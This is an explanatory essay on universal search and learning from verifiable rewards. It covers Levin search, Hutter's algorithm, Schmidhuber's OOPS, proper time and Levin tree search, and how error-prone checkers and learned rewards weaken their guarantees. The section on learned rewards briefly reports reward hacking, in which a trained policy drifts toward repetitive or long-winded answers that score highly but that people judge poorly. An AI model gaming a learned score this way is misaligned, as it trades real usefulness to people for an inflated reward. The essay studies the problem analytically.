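# Learning from verifiable rewards: universal solvers with checkable answers, and what changes when the reward is learned

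## What it means for an answer to be checkable

A problem has a checkable answer when a mechanical procedure can tell whether a proposed answer is right, even if nobody knows how to find one. Examples include solving a sudoku and proving a theorem in a formal language. Theorists have studied such problems since the early 1970s, when Leonid Levin described universal search, a single procedure that solves any of them at most a constant factor slower than the best method for that problem. Half a century later, developers of language models took up the same kind of problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks a model's answers and training makes the accepted kind of answer more likely. Levin's guarantee holds only if the checker never makes mistakes, but RLVR often uses checkers that do. Much other training relies on a score from a second model, which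 has learned to give it from human judgements.

Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem and has stated it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean has a kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of the logic. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Or suppose someone wants a function that sorts customer records and has written forty tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A computer can run any candidate function on all forty and report whether it passed.

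A program can only partly check whether a letter to a tenant who has fallen behind on rent is helpful. It can confirm that the letter names the right sum and fits on a page, but it has no rule for judging whether the letter is kind without being vague, or whether the tenant will know what to do after reading it. In the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) list politeness and tone among the qualities that are hard to define as one correct response. They add that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

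### Witnesses and oracles

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2026) puts tasks like the proof and the sorting function into one form. Let x be the problem and y a proposed answer. A computable function f(x,y), one that a program can evaluate in finite time, returns 1 if y solves x and 0 otherwise. An answer with f(x,y) = 1 is a *witness* for x. For the theorem, x is the formal statement, y is the text of a proof, and f is 1 when the kernel accepts the proof. For the sorting function, x is the task with its forty tests, y is the source code, and f is 1 when the code passes all the tests.

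A *checker* is any procedure that takes a problem x and a candidate answer y and returns a verdict or a score. A *verification oracle* is a checker that is always right and that a solver can query on any candidate.

Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, describes this family of tasks as inverting functions that are easy to compute. It is quick to read off which theorem a finished proof establishes, but hard to find a proof of a given theorem. The final check is reliable but takes time, which Levin counts as part of the solver's running time because a definition that leaves it out can allow fake speed-ups.

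Whether a checker is exact depends on how f is defined. Running the forty tests is an exact check of "passes these forty tests" but a fallible check of "sorts correctly on every input", since a program can pass all forty and fail on a forty-first. Proof checkers have the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, point out that Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement captures the intended problem. If a careless translation into Lean leaves contradictory hypotheses, anything follows from them, and the kernel will correctly accept a short proof of a theorem with no content.

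### Why patience is enough

With an oracle, a very simple solver works. It lists possible answers as bit strings in order of length and checks each with the oracle until one is accepted. If a witness of n bits exists, the solver needs at most 2^(n+1) − 1 checks, which is the number of strings with n bits or fewer, including the empty string. It cannot stop on a wrong answer, because it stops only when the oracle accepts and the oracle accepts only witnesses.

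Checking candidates one after another works as long as every check finishes. But candidate programs sometimes loop forever on a test, and a solver that waits for one of them never reaches the next candidate. Dovetailing avoids this by giving the first candidate one step of computing time, then the first two another step each, then the first three, and so on, so that each candidate eventually gets as much time as its check needs. Practical test runners instead impose a time limit, which in effect becomes part of f.

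Trying every possible witness becomes impractical as witnesses get longer. At a billion checks a second, finding a witness of 40 bits, or five characters of ordinary text, takes at most about 37 minutes. Finding one of 80 bits, or ten characters, can take 77 million years, and most proofs are longer than that. Levin's universal search is far faster whenever a short, fast program for producing the answer exists, because it searches over programs instead of answers.

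If x has no witness and the possible answers are finite in number, as with a sudoku grid, the solver can try them all and report that none works. But proofs can be of any length, so a search for a proof of an unprovable statement can run forever. Achille and Soatto allow a search program either to return an error or to never halt on a problem without a witness. In general, an observer cannot tell a search that needs another week from one that will never succeed. Better engineering cannot remove this difficulty altogether, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of a sufficiently expressive logic, whether it has a proof. A user can cap the length of the proof, and if the solver then tries every candidate without success, the user knows that no proof within that length exists.

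### From accuracy to speed

By contrast, a program that labels photographs of birds gets one guess per photograph and has no way to confirm it, however long it runs. Its makers fit it to labelled photographs, hope that new ones will resemble the old, and judge it by its error rate on photographs it has not seen, an approach called inductive inference. Achille and Soatto use the term transductive inference, which they take from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, for the case where a solver reasons about the particular instance in front of it. In their setting, the solver can also use f to test each idea.

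Training cannot make such a solver more accurate, since it could already prove every provable theorem without having studied any mathematics. Achille and Soatto observe that a training set contributes no Shannon information to the task, because f already determines which strings are proofs of x and leaves no uncertainty for the data to reduce. Training can still make the solver faster by helping it try the right candidate sooner. A prover trained on many proofs that use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality will try it early, and may finish in an hour when blind enumeration would take billions of years. The interesting question is therefore how long the solver takes rather than how often it is right.

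Real solvers have time limits, so their results still come as percentages. A prover that gets an hour per theorem and proves 60 out of 100 has a success rate of 60%. Its 40 failures are unfinished searches, not false proofs, and a faster prover or a longer time limit might turn some of them into successes, whereas more speed or time wouldn't correct the bird classifier's mistakes.

### Policies and learned rewards

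A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. This distribution, π(y|x), is called the *policy*, and the model answers by sampling from it. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error. The model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards. In the general theory, an agent takes a long series of actions and the rewards add up. For language models, as Liu and colleagues explain, many methods simplify this by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses f(x,y) as the reward where f is available.

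The letter can't be checked by plugging in an f, so developers build a substitute for the check. They show people two letters written for the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a model that predicts those preferences by giving every letter a score. This score, called a *learned reward*, stands in for the letter's true usefulness, which nobody observes directly.

Developers can test the stand-in on comparisons they held back from the fitting, but Liu and colleagues argue that a good result there is not sufficient. Once training pushes the policy to maximise the score, the policy starts to produce letters unlike the ones people compared, and it tends to end up with letters whose scores are too high, a problem usually called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and long-winded outputs that score well but that people judge poorly.

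### Checkers that err

Some checkers fall between the oracle and the learned reward. They return a definite verdict, but it is sometimes wrong. A checker's *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. An oracle has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two kinds of checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program that compares final answers with a key accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Such a program can reject a correct answer when, for example, the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

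If a checker rejects a correct answer, the solver has to keep searching for another, and it never finishes if there was only one. Accepting a wrong answer ends the search with that wrong answer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), an account of training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, describes a checker designed around this difference. Two versions of the model each judge every proof eight times, and a proof is accepted only if all 16 judgments are favourable.

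Even a fairly low false positive rate can leave most accepted answers wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) ran programs written by Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on the public tests of several programming benchmarks. On TACO, the tests rejected 87.9% of the wrong programs, for a false positive rate of 12.1%, and accepted every correct one. But 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong, because correct programs were rare. The figures fit a batch of 1,000 in which about 62 programs are correct and all of them pass, while 938 are wrong and about 113 of those pass. On LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, where the model did better, 24.0% and 20.7% of the passing programs were wrong.

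How strongly a pass suggests that an answer is correct therefore depends on where the candidates come from, and the checker's error rates can also vary with the source. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without an answer key, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. An error rate measured on one model's output is weak evidence of how the checker will do on another's.

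| Checker | Example | What a pass or a high score establishes | What longer search brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Lean's kernel, for a formal statement | The answer is a witness | A witness, if one exists |
| Fallible | Tests, as a check that a program is correct on all inputs | The answer is more likely to be right, by an amount that depends on the error rates and on how many candidates were right to begin with | More chances to find a correct answer, and more chances to accept a wrong one |
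| Learned reward | A model fitted to people's choices between letters | People would probably prefer it, so far as it resembles what they compared | Higher scores, with no guarantee of better letters |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks learned checkers below executable ones because the learned checkers' soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed". *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a position paper, gives three requirements for a good checker: its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less work to run than a candidate takes to produce, and no generator can learn to get reward from it for false claims. According to that paper, only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games qualify. Given what Xu and colleagues measured, program execution qualifies only in a narrow sense. Running a program reliably shows what it does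 on the inputs tested, but the incorrect programs that passed failed on other inputs.

### What the theory leaves out

Achille and Soatto's theorems assume that an oracle supplies the reward or verifies the solution, a restriction they call "admittedly narrow". They acknowledge that most real problems combine learning from data under uncertainty with reasoning about the instance at hand. They do not address the case where the two are intertwined and the reward, or an efficient approximation to it, must itself be learned. They consider rewards on a continuous scale as well as yes-or-no verdicts, but the solver still sees the true reward of each answer it tries. When the reward function is unknown, they write, one again faces the problem of learning it inductively.

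They also say they believe the basic mechanisms extend beyond the verifiable setting. They may be right, but they offer no theorem for it, and the claim could fail when the reward is learned. A solver that searches faster against a learned reward will find high-scoring letters sooner, but more search time can't show whether those letters are good. That depends on how accurate the score is, which is the same sort of question as the bird classifier's error rate.

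## Universal search: trying every program in a fair order

Universal search lists programs instead of answers. A 20-bit program can print an answer a million bits long, so a solver that runs short programs can find answers it could never reach by listing answers directly.

Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) is two pages long, and its abstract describes a different result, that several well-known search problems are as hard as any problem of their type. In *The New AI* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber writes that the procedure now called Levin search "may be the algorithm Levin was referring to".

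### The schedule

Because some programs never halt, Levin search works in phases i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In phase i, it takes every program whose length l is at most i bits, gives it the problem x as input and runs it for 2^(i−l) steps. Those steps must cover both writing an answer y and computing f(x,y). If f returns 1, the search prints y and stops. If no program succeeds, the next phase starts from scratch and gives each program twice as many steps.

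In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one, while an 11-bit program doesn't run until phase 11. An extra bit of length delays a program as much as doubling its running time. The search completes programs roughly in order of l + log2 t, where l is a program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it needs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) defines a string's Levin complexity as the smallest value of this sum over all programs that print the string.

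To limit the running time of each phase, the schedule requires the programs to form a prefix-free code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If we write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of length l is 2^(−l). No sequence of tosses can produce two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality. In phase i, each program runs for at most 2^i · 2^(−l) steps, so the whole phase takes at most 2^i steps. If every bit string counted as a program, there would be 2^l programs of length l, so each length would take 2^i steps and phase i would take i times as long.

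### The proof

Suppose a program p of length l takes t steps to write a correct answer to x and have it checked. The search runs p to completion in the first phase i in which p's allowance, 2^(i−l) steps, is at least t. Because the allowance doubles with each phase, it is less than 2t in phase i, so 2^i is less than 2 · 2^l · t. Phases 1 through i take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps in total, which is less than 2 · 2^i. The search therefore stops within 4 · 2^l · t steps. Chedid, following a proof by Ray Solomonoff, gets half this bound by assuming that p uses up its final allowance exactly.

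The factor 4 · 2^l depends on p but not on x. If p is the best sudoku program, Levin search is slower than p by at most this factor on puzzles of every size, even if nobody knows that p exists.

For a program p with l = 20 and t = 1,000, the bound is 4 · 2^20 · 1,000, or about 4.2 billion steps. The actual search takes at most 2.1 billion, because p finishes in phase 30, where it gets 1,024 steps. If the same program had a 10-bit code, it would finish in phase 20, after at most 2.1 million steps, so removing ten bits makes the search 1,024 times faster. The table gives the wait for other lengths, with t = 1,000 and a machine that runs a billion steps a second.

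| Length of the program | Steps before the search stops, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2.1 million | 2 milliseconds |
| 20 bits | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 40 bits | 2.3 × 10^15 | 26 days |
| 60 bits | 2.4 × 10^21 | 75,000 years |
| 100 bits | 2.6 × 10^33 | 8 × 10^16 years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, so the plain algorithm is far too slow for nearly any program a person would write. But the length of the answer hardly matters. If a 20-bit program prints a million-bit witness and has it checked in two million steps, the search finds the witness in about 73 minutes, whereas listing all 2^1,000,000 million-bit strings would be infeasible.

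Even a cruder schedule can be at most a constant factor slower than Levin search. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses one by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, which slows program k by a factor of about 2^k. A 20-bit program might be number 1,000,000 on the list, so this schedule would slow it by a factor of about 2^1,000,000, compared with about 2^20 under Levin search. But Levin search is itself a program with a fixed place on the list, so the crude schedule runs it too, slowed by a constant factor.

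### Where the proof uses the checker

The time bound assumes that the checker accepts p's answer. If the checker rejected that answer, the search would pass over p in phase i and every later phase, and the proof would give no stopping time.

The search is guaranteed to return a correct answer only if the checker rejects everything that isn't a witness. In the example, the search may run hundreds of millions of programs before p finishes, and many of them print something. If one of those outputs passes the check, the search stops early, which is good only if the output is a witness.

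The time t also includes the checker's own running time. Schmidhuber points out that this automatically penalises results that are hard to test. It also means the search can't take less time than a single check.

Without a checker, the schedule still runs but no longer solves anything. Hutter requires verification because a program can output anything. A very short program that prints "0" halts almost at once, and p's correct answer appears in phase 30 among a vast number of other outputs. The solver has no way to pick it out, or to determine whether to stop there or go on to phase 31. A vote among the programs wouldn't help, since it would favour whatever is easiest to print.

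### Hutter's algorithm: checking programs instead of answers

Some problems have an exact definition but no quick check. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n^3 steps, and Volker Strassen found one that takes about c · n^2.81 for some constant c. Hutter knew of no way to check a product faster than Strassen's method computes it, so Levin search could never reveal a faster method. His algorithm, published in 2002, avoids this problem by checking programs instead of individual answers. It starts from a specification of the problem, which can be a slow program p* known to be correct, and looks for proofs that another program p gives the same output as p* on every input and finishes within a time bound t_p(x).

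Three processes run side by side:

- Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in a formal logic, and whenever one establishes that a program p is equivalent to p* and runs within a bound t_p, it adds the pair to a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It computes the time bounds on the list for the input x at hand, giving shorter pairs a larger share of its time in the manner of Levin search, and keeps track of the program with the smallest bound so far.
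- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the current favourite for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, switching whenever B finds a better one. When a run halts, C prints the result and ends the whole computation.

For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p(x)) + c_p,

where time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to compute the bound itself. The 5 comes from process C. The run that finishes has an allowance of at most twice t_p(x), all the runs up to then add up to at most four times t_p(x), and C works at 80% speed. The other constants are d_p = 40 · 2^(length of p + length of t_p) and c_p = 40 · 2^(length of the proof + 1) · O((length of the proof)^2).

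On large inputs, the slowdown is almost entirely the factor of 5, because d_p multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound, which is tiny for matrix multiplication. Nobody has found a method that multiplies matrices in d · n^2 · log n steps, but if one exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm multiplies them in 5d · n^2 · log n steps plus a constant. However, a proof of just 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, makes the constant c_p more than 10^302 steps, and a fully formal proof about a useful program would be far longer. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He adds that a solver facing many inputs needs to spend these c_p steps only once, because process A doesn't depend on x and can continue where it left off.

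Chedid claims to have removed the additive constant with a variant that is slower than the best program by only a factor of order (length of the proof)^2. The claim doesn't hold for small inputs. His algorithm reaches a proof only after its time budget has grown to 2^(length of the proof), so it takes that exponential time even on easy inputs. His analysis omits this time because it assumes that the search stops before the budget exceeds t_p(x).

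Hutter's algorithm still depends on an exact checker, but the checker now tests proofs about programs. The search therefore ignores a fast, correct program if nobody can prove it correct. Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones, and Hutter avoids this difficulty by considering only programs with proofs. The method also needs an exact specification to compare programs with, and Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all".

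### How experience shortens the search

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm learn nothing from one problem that would speed up the next. Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction by short programs, thought this was the wrong way to build a problem-solving machine, since people rely on what they have solved before. Chedid recounts that in 1985 Solomonoff proposed storing the solutions to earlier problems so that new programs could refer to them instead of repeating them.

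Suppose a program consists of five routines of 40 bits each, 200 bits in all. If the machine has a store of 256 routines that includes these five, it can refer to each with 8 bits, and the program shrinks to 40 bits. The search becomes 2^160 times faster. But keeping every routine makes the store bigger and the references longer. With 65,536 routines, each reference takes 16 bits and the program takes 80. Giving common routines shorter references reduces this growth. If one in every four references is to the same routine, that reference need only be 2 bits long, since −log2(1/4) = 2.

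More generally, any probability distribution P over programs can replace program length. In phase i, program q gets P(q) · 2^i steps, and by the same proof the search stops within 4t/P(q) steps. Learning then means changing P to make useful programs more probable. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff describes a machine that starts with very simple problems, builds a distribution from their solutions, uses it to search for solutions to harder problems, and repeats. For language models, the ratio of time to probability is called *proper time*, with one run of the model in place of the program.

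In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried a direct version called adaptive Levin search. Whenever the search solves a problem with program q, it raises P(q) by a set learning rate and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. A restricted form solved some small reinforcement learning tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and traditional methods failed. But Schmidhuber admits in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that the adjustments are rather arbitrary and can slow down later searches, because the program that solves the next problem may be among those whose probability was lowered.

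His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, was designed to limit that damage. It stores each successful program in memory that later programs can read, call and copy but cannot overwrite. For a new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and the other half on fresh programs. If the old solution doesn't help, the search takes about twice as long as it would with fresh programs alone. Candidate programs can also change the probabilities of their own next instructions, so a program may learn to search better.

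In Schmidhuber's experiment, OOPS first learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. It then moved to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days it found a program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. The shortest solution for 30 disks has 2^30 − 1 moves, more than a billion, but a short recursive program generates all of them. Schmidhuber reports that reusing code from the first task made the search 1,000 times faster. But he had supplied instructions suited to the puzzle and chosen a warm-up task that also calls for recursion, so the result is weak evidence of how OOPS would do on tasks in an unhelpful order.

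### Whether the constants make it useless

An obvious objection is that a guarantee is useless in practice if it includes a factor of 2^500. Schmidhuber accepts this for both Levin search and Hutter's algorithm. He quotes Levin's own remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite" and says one may regard both methods as academic exercises.

That seems right for the plain algorithms, but the factor is about 1/P(q), so it depends on P, which the designer can choose or the machine can learn. Schmidhuber therefore replaces the asymptotic guarantee with one that includes constant factors, which he calls bias-optimality. A search is n-bias-optimal if, for any total time T, it solves every problem that has a solution q it can create and test within P(q) · T/n, where P(q) is the solution's probability. Given P, such a search wastes at most a factor of n, and for OOPS he gives 8 as an example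 of a practical n.

The constants are small when the list of candidates is short. Schmidhuber gives the example of a programmer who can't decide between depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end before trying another, and breadth-first search, which looks at all the short lines first. The wrong choice can slow the work by a factor of 10,000. Running both side by side takes at most about twice as long as running the better one alone.

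Part of the objection still stands, because no theorem supplies a good P. Bias-optimality guarantees that the search uses its probabilities fairly, even if they are terrible. If every useful program has a probability of 2^(−500), the search is still optimal but won't finish in any practical amount of time. Whether experience can raise that probability enough depends on how much new problems have in common with old ones.

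### As fast as the best algorithm, however fast that is

The guarantee is only relative to the best program, and the proof doesn't establish how fast that program is. Nobody knows whether P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If it is true, then Levin search, published in 1973, already finds witnesses for all such problems in polynomial time.

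The 3-SAT problem is to set n true-or-false variables so that every clause in a formula holds, where each clause is a condition on at most three of the variables. Checking one setting is easy, but trying them all takes about 2^n checks. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. Theorists have since used it to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithm.

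On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm, and Anthropic announced a disproof too. Each algorithm counts the settings that satisfy a formula. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)). The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

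If that is correct, Levin search solves satisfiable 3-SAT formulas faster than the hypothesis allows. A program that can count solutions can also find one by fixing the variables one at a time and keeping each choice that leaves at least one solution. This takes about n counts, which barely affects the total time. Levin search runs every program, including this one, so it solves every satisfiable 3-SAT formula within a constant factor of the new time. It was equally fast in 1999, when the hypothesis implied that no such program existed. If a formula has no solution, the search never stops because there is no witness to find.

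The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) looks sound. A machine-checked proof and a second algorithm from another laboratory are strong evidence for it, though outside review was only starting when the news broke. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead an independent examination but warned that their involvement did not certify the result. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but the weaker bound still refutes ETH. By November, Brunner and colleagues were treating the hypothesis as false. Others were more reserved. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent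 Running Times* (2026) says the two preprints "claim to refute" it, and in December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still called the results claims.

Nobody knows yet how fast the best algorithm for 3-SAT is, and neither result settles whether P = NP. Brunner and colleagues point out that an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, is still plausible. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms are slower than that.

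They are no use in practice either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates how large a formula must be before the proven bound beats the best earlier methods. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, it lowers the figure from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, or roughly 10^126. For 3-SAT in general, it estimates 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Levin search would multiply the running time by a further 2^l, where l is the length of the algorithm's program.

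## Language models as universal solvers

Levin search runs programs that behave the same way every time. A language model reasons by writing out its steps in ordinary text, called a chain of thought. It samples this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so two runs on the same problem can differ from the first line. Achille and Soatto show that the theory of universal search also applies to such a random process if running time is defined suitably.

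In one example, a model has to find the largest zero of x^3 + 5x^2 − 74x + 120. It writes that any rational zero must divide 120, tries 1 and −1 without success, finds that 2 works, divides by (x − 2) and arrives at the zeros 2, 5 and −12. Its text mixes instructions, results and comments, and the model isn't following a program written in advance.

Achille and Soatto describe the model as a process that moves from state to state. The prompt sets the first state, each token leads to the next state, and the process ends when the model stops reasoning and answers. A complete run is a trajectory h. Its length T(h) is the number of steps, and its probability ν(h) is the product of the step probabilities. An ordinary program is the special case in which every step has probability 1.

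### Proper time

The length of a successful run can understate the work a random process requires. Suppose the task is to find the n-bit string that a function maps to a given output, and the only way is to try strings. A deterministic program may have to try all 2^n. A random one can guess the first k bits and try every possibility for the rest, which takes 2^(n−k) steps. With n = 30 and k = 20, that is 1,024 steps instead of about a billion, but the guess is right only about once in a million runs.

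Dividing length by probability removes the illusion, because 2^(n−k) / 2^(−k) = 2^n for every k. Achille and Soatto define the *proper time* of an answer y to a problem x as

τ(x ⇒ y) = the minimum of T(h)/ν(h) over all trajectories h that lead from x to y.

For a deterministic program, this is the ordinary running time. Its base-2 logarithm is the code length of the trajectory plus log2 T(h), the same kind of sum that determines the order in which Levin search tries programs.

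### Levin tree search

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau et al., 2018) introduced Levin tree search, a deterministic algorithm that finds a solution within its proper time. The trajectories form a tree, with the problem at the root and a branch for each possible next step. The algorithm keeps a list of trajectories, repeatedly picks the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability, and replaces it with all the trajectories that extend it by one step. It stops when it picks a finished trajectory whose answer passes the check.

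The search follows a line of thought while its steps remain likely. Once unlikely steps or length have raised the ratio far enough, the search switches to another line, and it may return to the first one later.

The proof is short. Let c be the proper time of the solution. As a trajectory gets longer, its probability can only fall or stay the same, so the ratio of length to probability never decreases along a branch. Every partial trajectory on the way to the solution therefore has a ratio of at most c. One of them is always on the list, so the algorithm only expands nodes whose length is at most c times their probability.

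The expanded nodes form a smaller tree, and each lies on the path to one of that tree's endpoints. A path of length L has L nodes besides the root, so the number of expanded nodes, not counting the root, is at most the sum of these paths' lengths. That sum is at most c times the sum of the endpoints' probabilities. No endpoint's path is the beginning of another's, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, as those of the programs in Levin search do. The search therefore expands at most c nodes besides the root.

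No algorithm can do much better than this bound on every problem. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a proof that for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm must, in the worst case, expand a number of nodes proportional to the solution's depth divided by its probability under the policy. The bound can be loose, though. If a binary tree has equally likely branches and the solution is ten steps down, the ratio is 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, but only 1,023 nodes lie above that depth.

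### The existence theorem

Proper time allows a short proof that universal solvers exist. Let m be a probability distribution over methods, each written as a program. The solver samples a method A from m and runs it on x. Achille and Soatto prove that for every method A that solves the task,

τ_U(x ⇒ y) ≤ C · τ_A(x ⇒ y) / m(A),

where U is the solver and C depends on A but not on x.

Choosing A takes one step and has probability m(A). A universal machine can then run A in a constant times τ_A steps, using Levin tree search if A is itself random. The whole trajectory has probability m(A), and the extra step at most doubles its length. Dividing length by probability gives the bound.

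If m gives a program of l bits the probability 2^(−l), the slowdown includes Levin's factor of 2^l. But m can also be a language model that has read the problem. If it gives the right method a probability of one in a thousand, the factor is 1,000, however long the method would be in a language not designed for the problem. Training can raise this probability and reduce C, which reflects how many steps the solver needs to imitate one step of A. Achille and Soatto give the example of a fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, which might take a model thousands of tokens to work through in text but only one call to a suitable tool.

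Difficulty grows quickly when a solution has several uncertain parts, because the probabilities of getting each part right multiply. Suppose a solution has two stages of ten steps each, and the model gets each stage right once in a thousand tries. Each stage alone has a proper time of 10,000. Both together take 20 steps and succeed once in a million tries, so the proper time of the whole solution is 20 million. If a checker could confirm the first stage before the second began, the total would be only 20,000.

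### Why running every sample to the end can fail

Achille and Soatto advise against the obvious way to use a language model with a checker, which is to sample an answer, let the model finish, check the result and repeat until one passes. They advise against it because the expected time can be infinite, even when success is likely and every run ends.

In a version of their example, a model solves a problem in 100 tokens 99% of the time. In the other 1% of runs it fails, after 2 tokens with probability 1/2, 4 tokens with probability 1/4, 8 tokens with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these lengths adds 0.01 tokens to the average, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite. The proper time is only 100/0.99, or about 101.

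The average running time is also infinite if a solver samples programs from any computable distribution that gives every program a nonzero probability. Infinitely many programs compute their own probability p, run for 1/p steps and stop, and each of them adds 1 to the average number of steps.

This argument is weaker against sampling from real language models, because they have a token limit. With a limit of 131,072 tokens, the average in the example is about 99.2. The argument still shows that the limit matters, and a developer has to choose it.

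### Restarts and sampling by running time

If a solver restarts after every t steps until it succeeds, and each run succeeds with probability F(t), it needs 1/F(t) runs on average, so its expected work is at most t/F(t). Suppose a model solves a problem within 1,000 tokens 10% of the time and within 10,000 tokens 40% of the time. The bound on expected work is then 10,000 tokens with the short limit and 25,000 with the long one. If the short runs succeeded only 1% of the time, the bound for the short limit would be 100,000 tokens, and the long limit would be better.

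F is usually unknown. In 1993 Michael Luby and colleagues published a restart schedule that works without it. The runs have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a run twice as long following every two runs of one length. The schedule spends about the same total time on each length, and the number of different lengths grows only logarithmically with the time spent. Its expected work is therefore at most of order τ* · log τ*, where τ* is the smallest possible value of t/F(t).

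τ* counts every successful trajectory, whereas proper time counts only the best one. Achille and Soatto state most of their results for proper time to keep the exposition simple, and say that they extend to τ*. For language models the difference can be enormous. Suppose a correct solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. That exact text has a probability of about 10^(−46) and a ratio of about 10^49. But if half of all runs reach a correct answer within 1,000 tokens, in whatever wording, restarts need at most 2,000 tokens on average. For long answers with many acceptable wordings, the guarantee for restarts is thus far more useful than the one for token-by-token tree search.

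Restarts also need less memory than Levin tree search. Achille and Soatto point out in their 2026 revision that the tree search may have to store as many states as the proper time, while a solver that restarts keeps only the current run. The drawback of restarting is that its bound holds only on average, whereas the tree search has a strict one.

Another remedy is to still run every sample to the end but make long runs rarer. The solver samples trajectory h with probability ν(h)/(Z · T(h)), where Z makes these probabilities sum to 1. A solution h* then takes Z · T(h*)/ν(h*) samples to appear on average. The average length of a sample is 1/Z, because T(h) cancels. The expected work is the product of the two, T(h*)/ν(h*), which is the proper time of h*.

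This is difficult because the solver must know how long a run will take before starting it. Achille and Soatto cite a result that even approximating the new distribution takes time doubly exponential in the inverse of the permitted error, and they suggest training a model to predict running times instead. The training rule they print can't be right, because it minimises a quantity that is linear in the new probabilities, which favours putting all the probability on the trajectories with the smallest coefficients. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood, with each sampled trajectory weighted by 1/T(h), would give the intended distribution.

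### The cost of checks and the need to go back

Levin's bound includes the time for checking, but Achille and Soatto's trajectory lengths leave out the work of the oracle that checks their solver's answers. We can easily include that work by treating the checker's steps as further steps of the trajectory, each with probability 1. The proofs still hold, but the times can grow a lot. For example, if a model writes a 1,000-token program and the tests take as long as generating another 9,000 tokens, the proper time is ten times as large.

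Their tree search also gets the model's probabilities from an oracle. A real solver has to run the network at each expansion, which usually takes more compute as the text gets longer.

The 2026 revision adds that the solver must be able to restart or undo its steps. It can do this when it writes proofs or tests code in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes have no outside effects. But an agent that has emailed the wrong person can't go back and try something else.

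### Whether language models are universal computers

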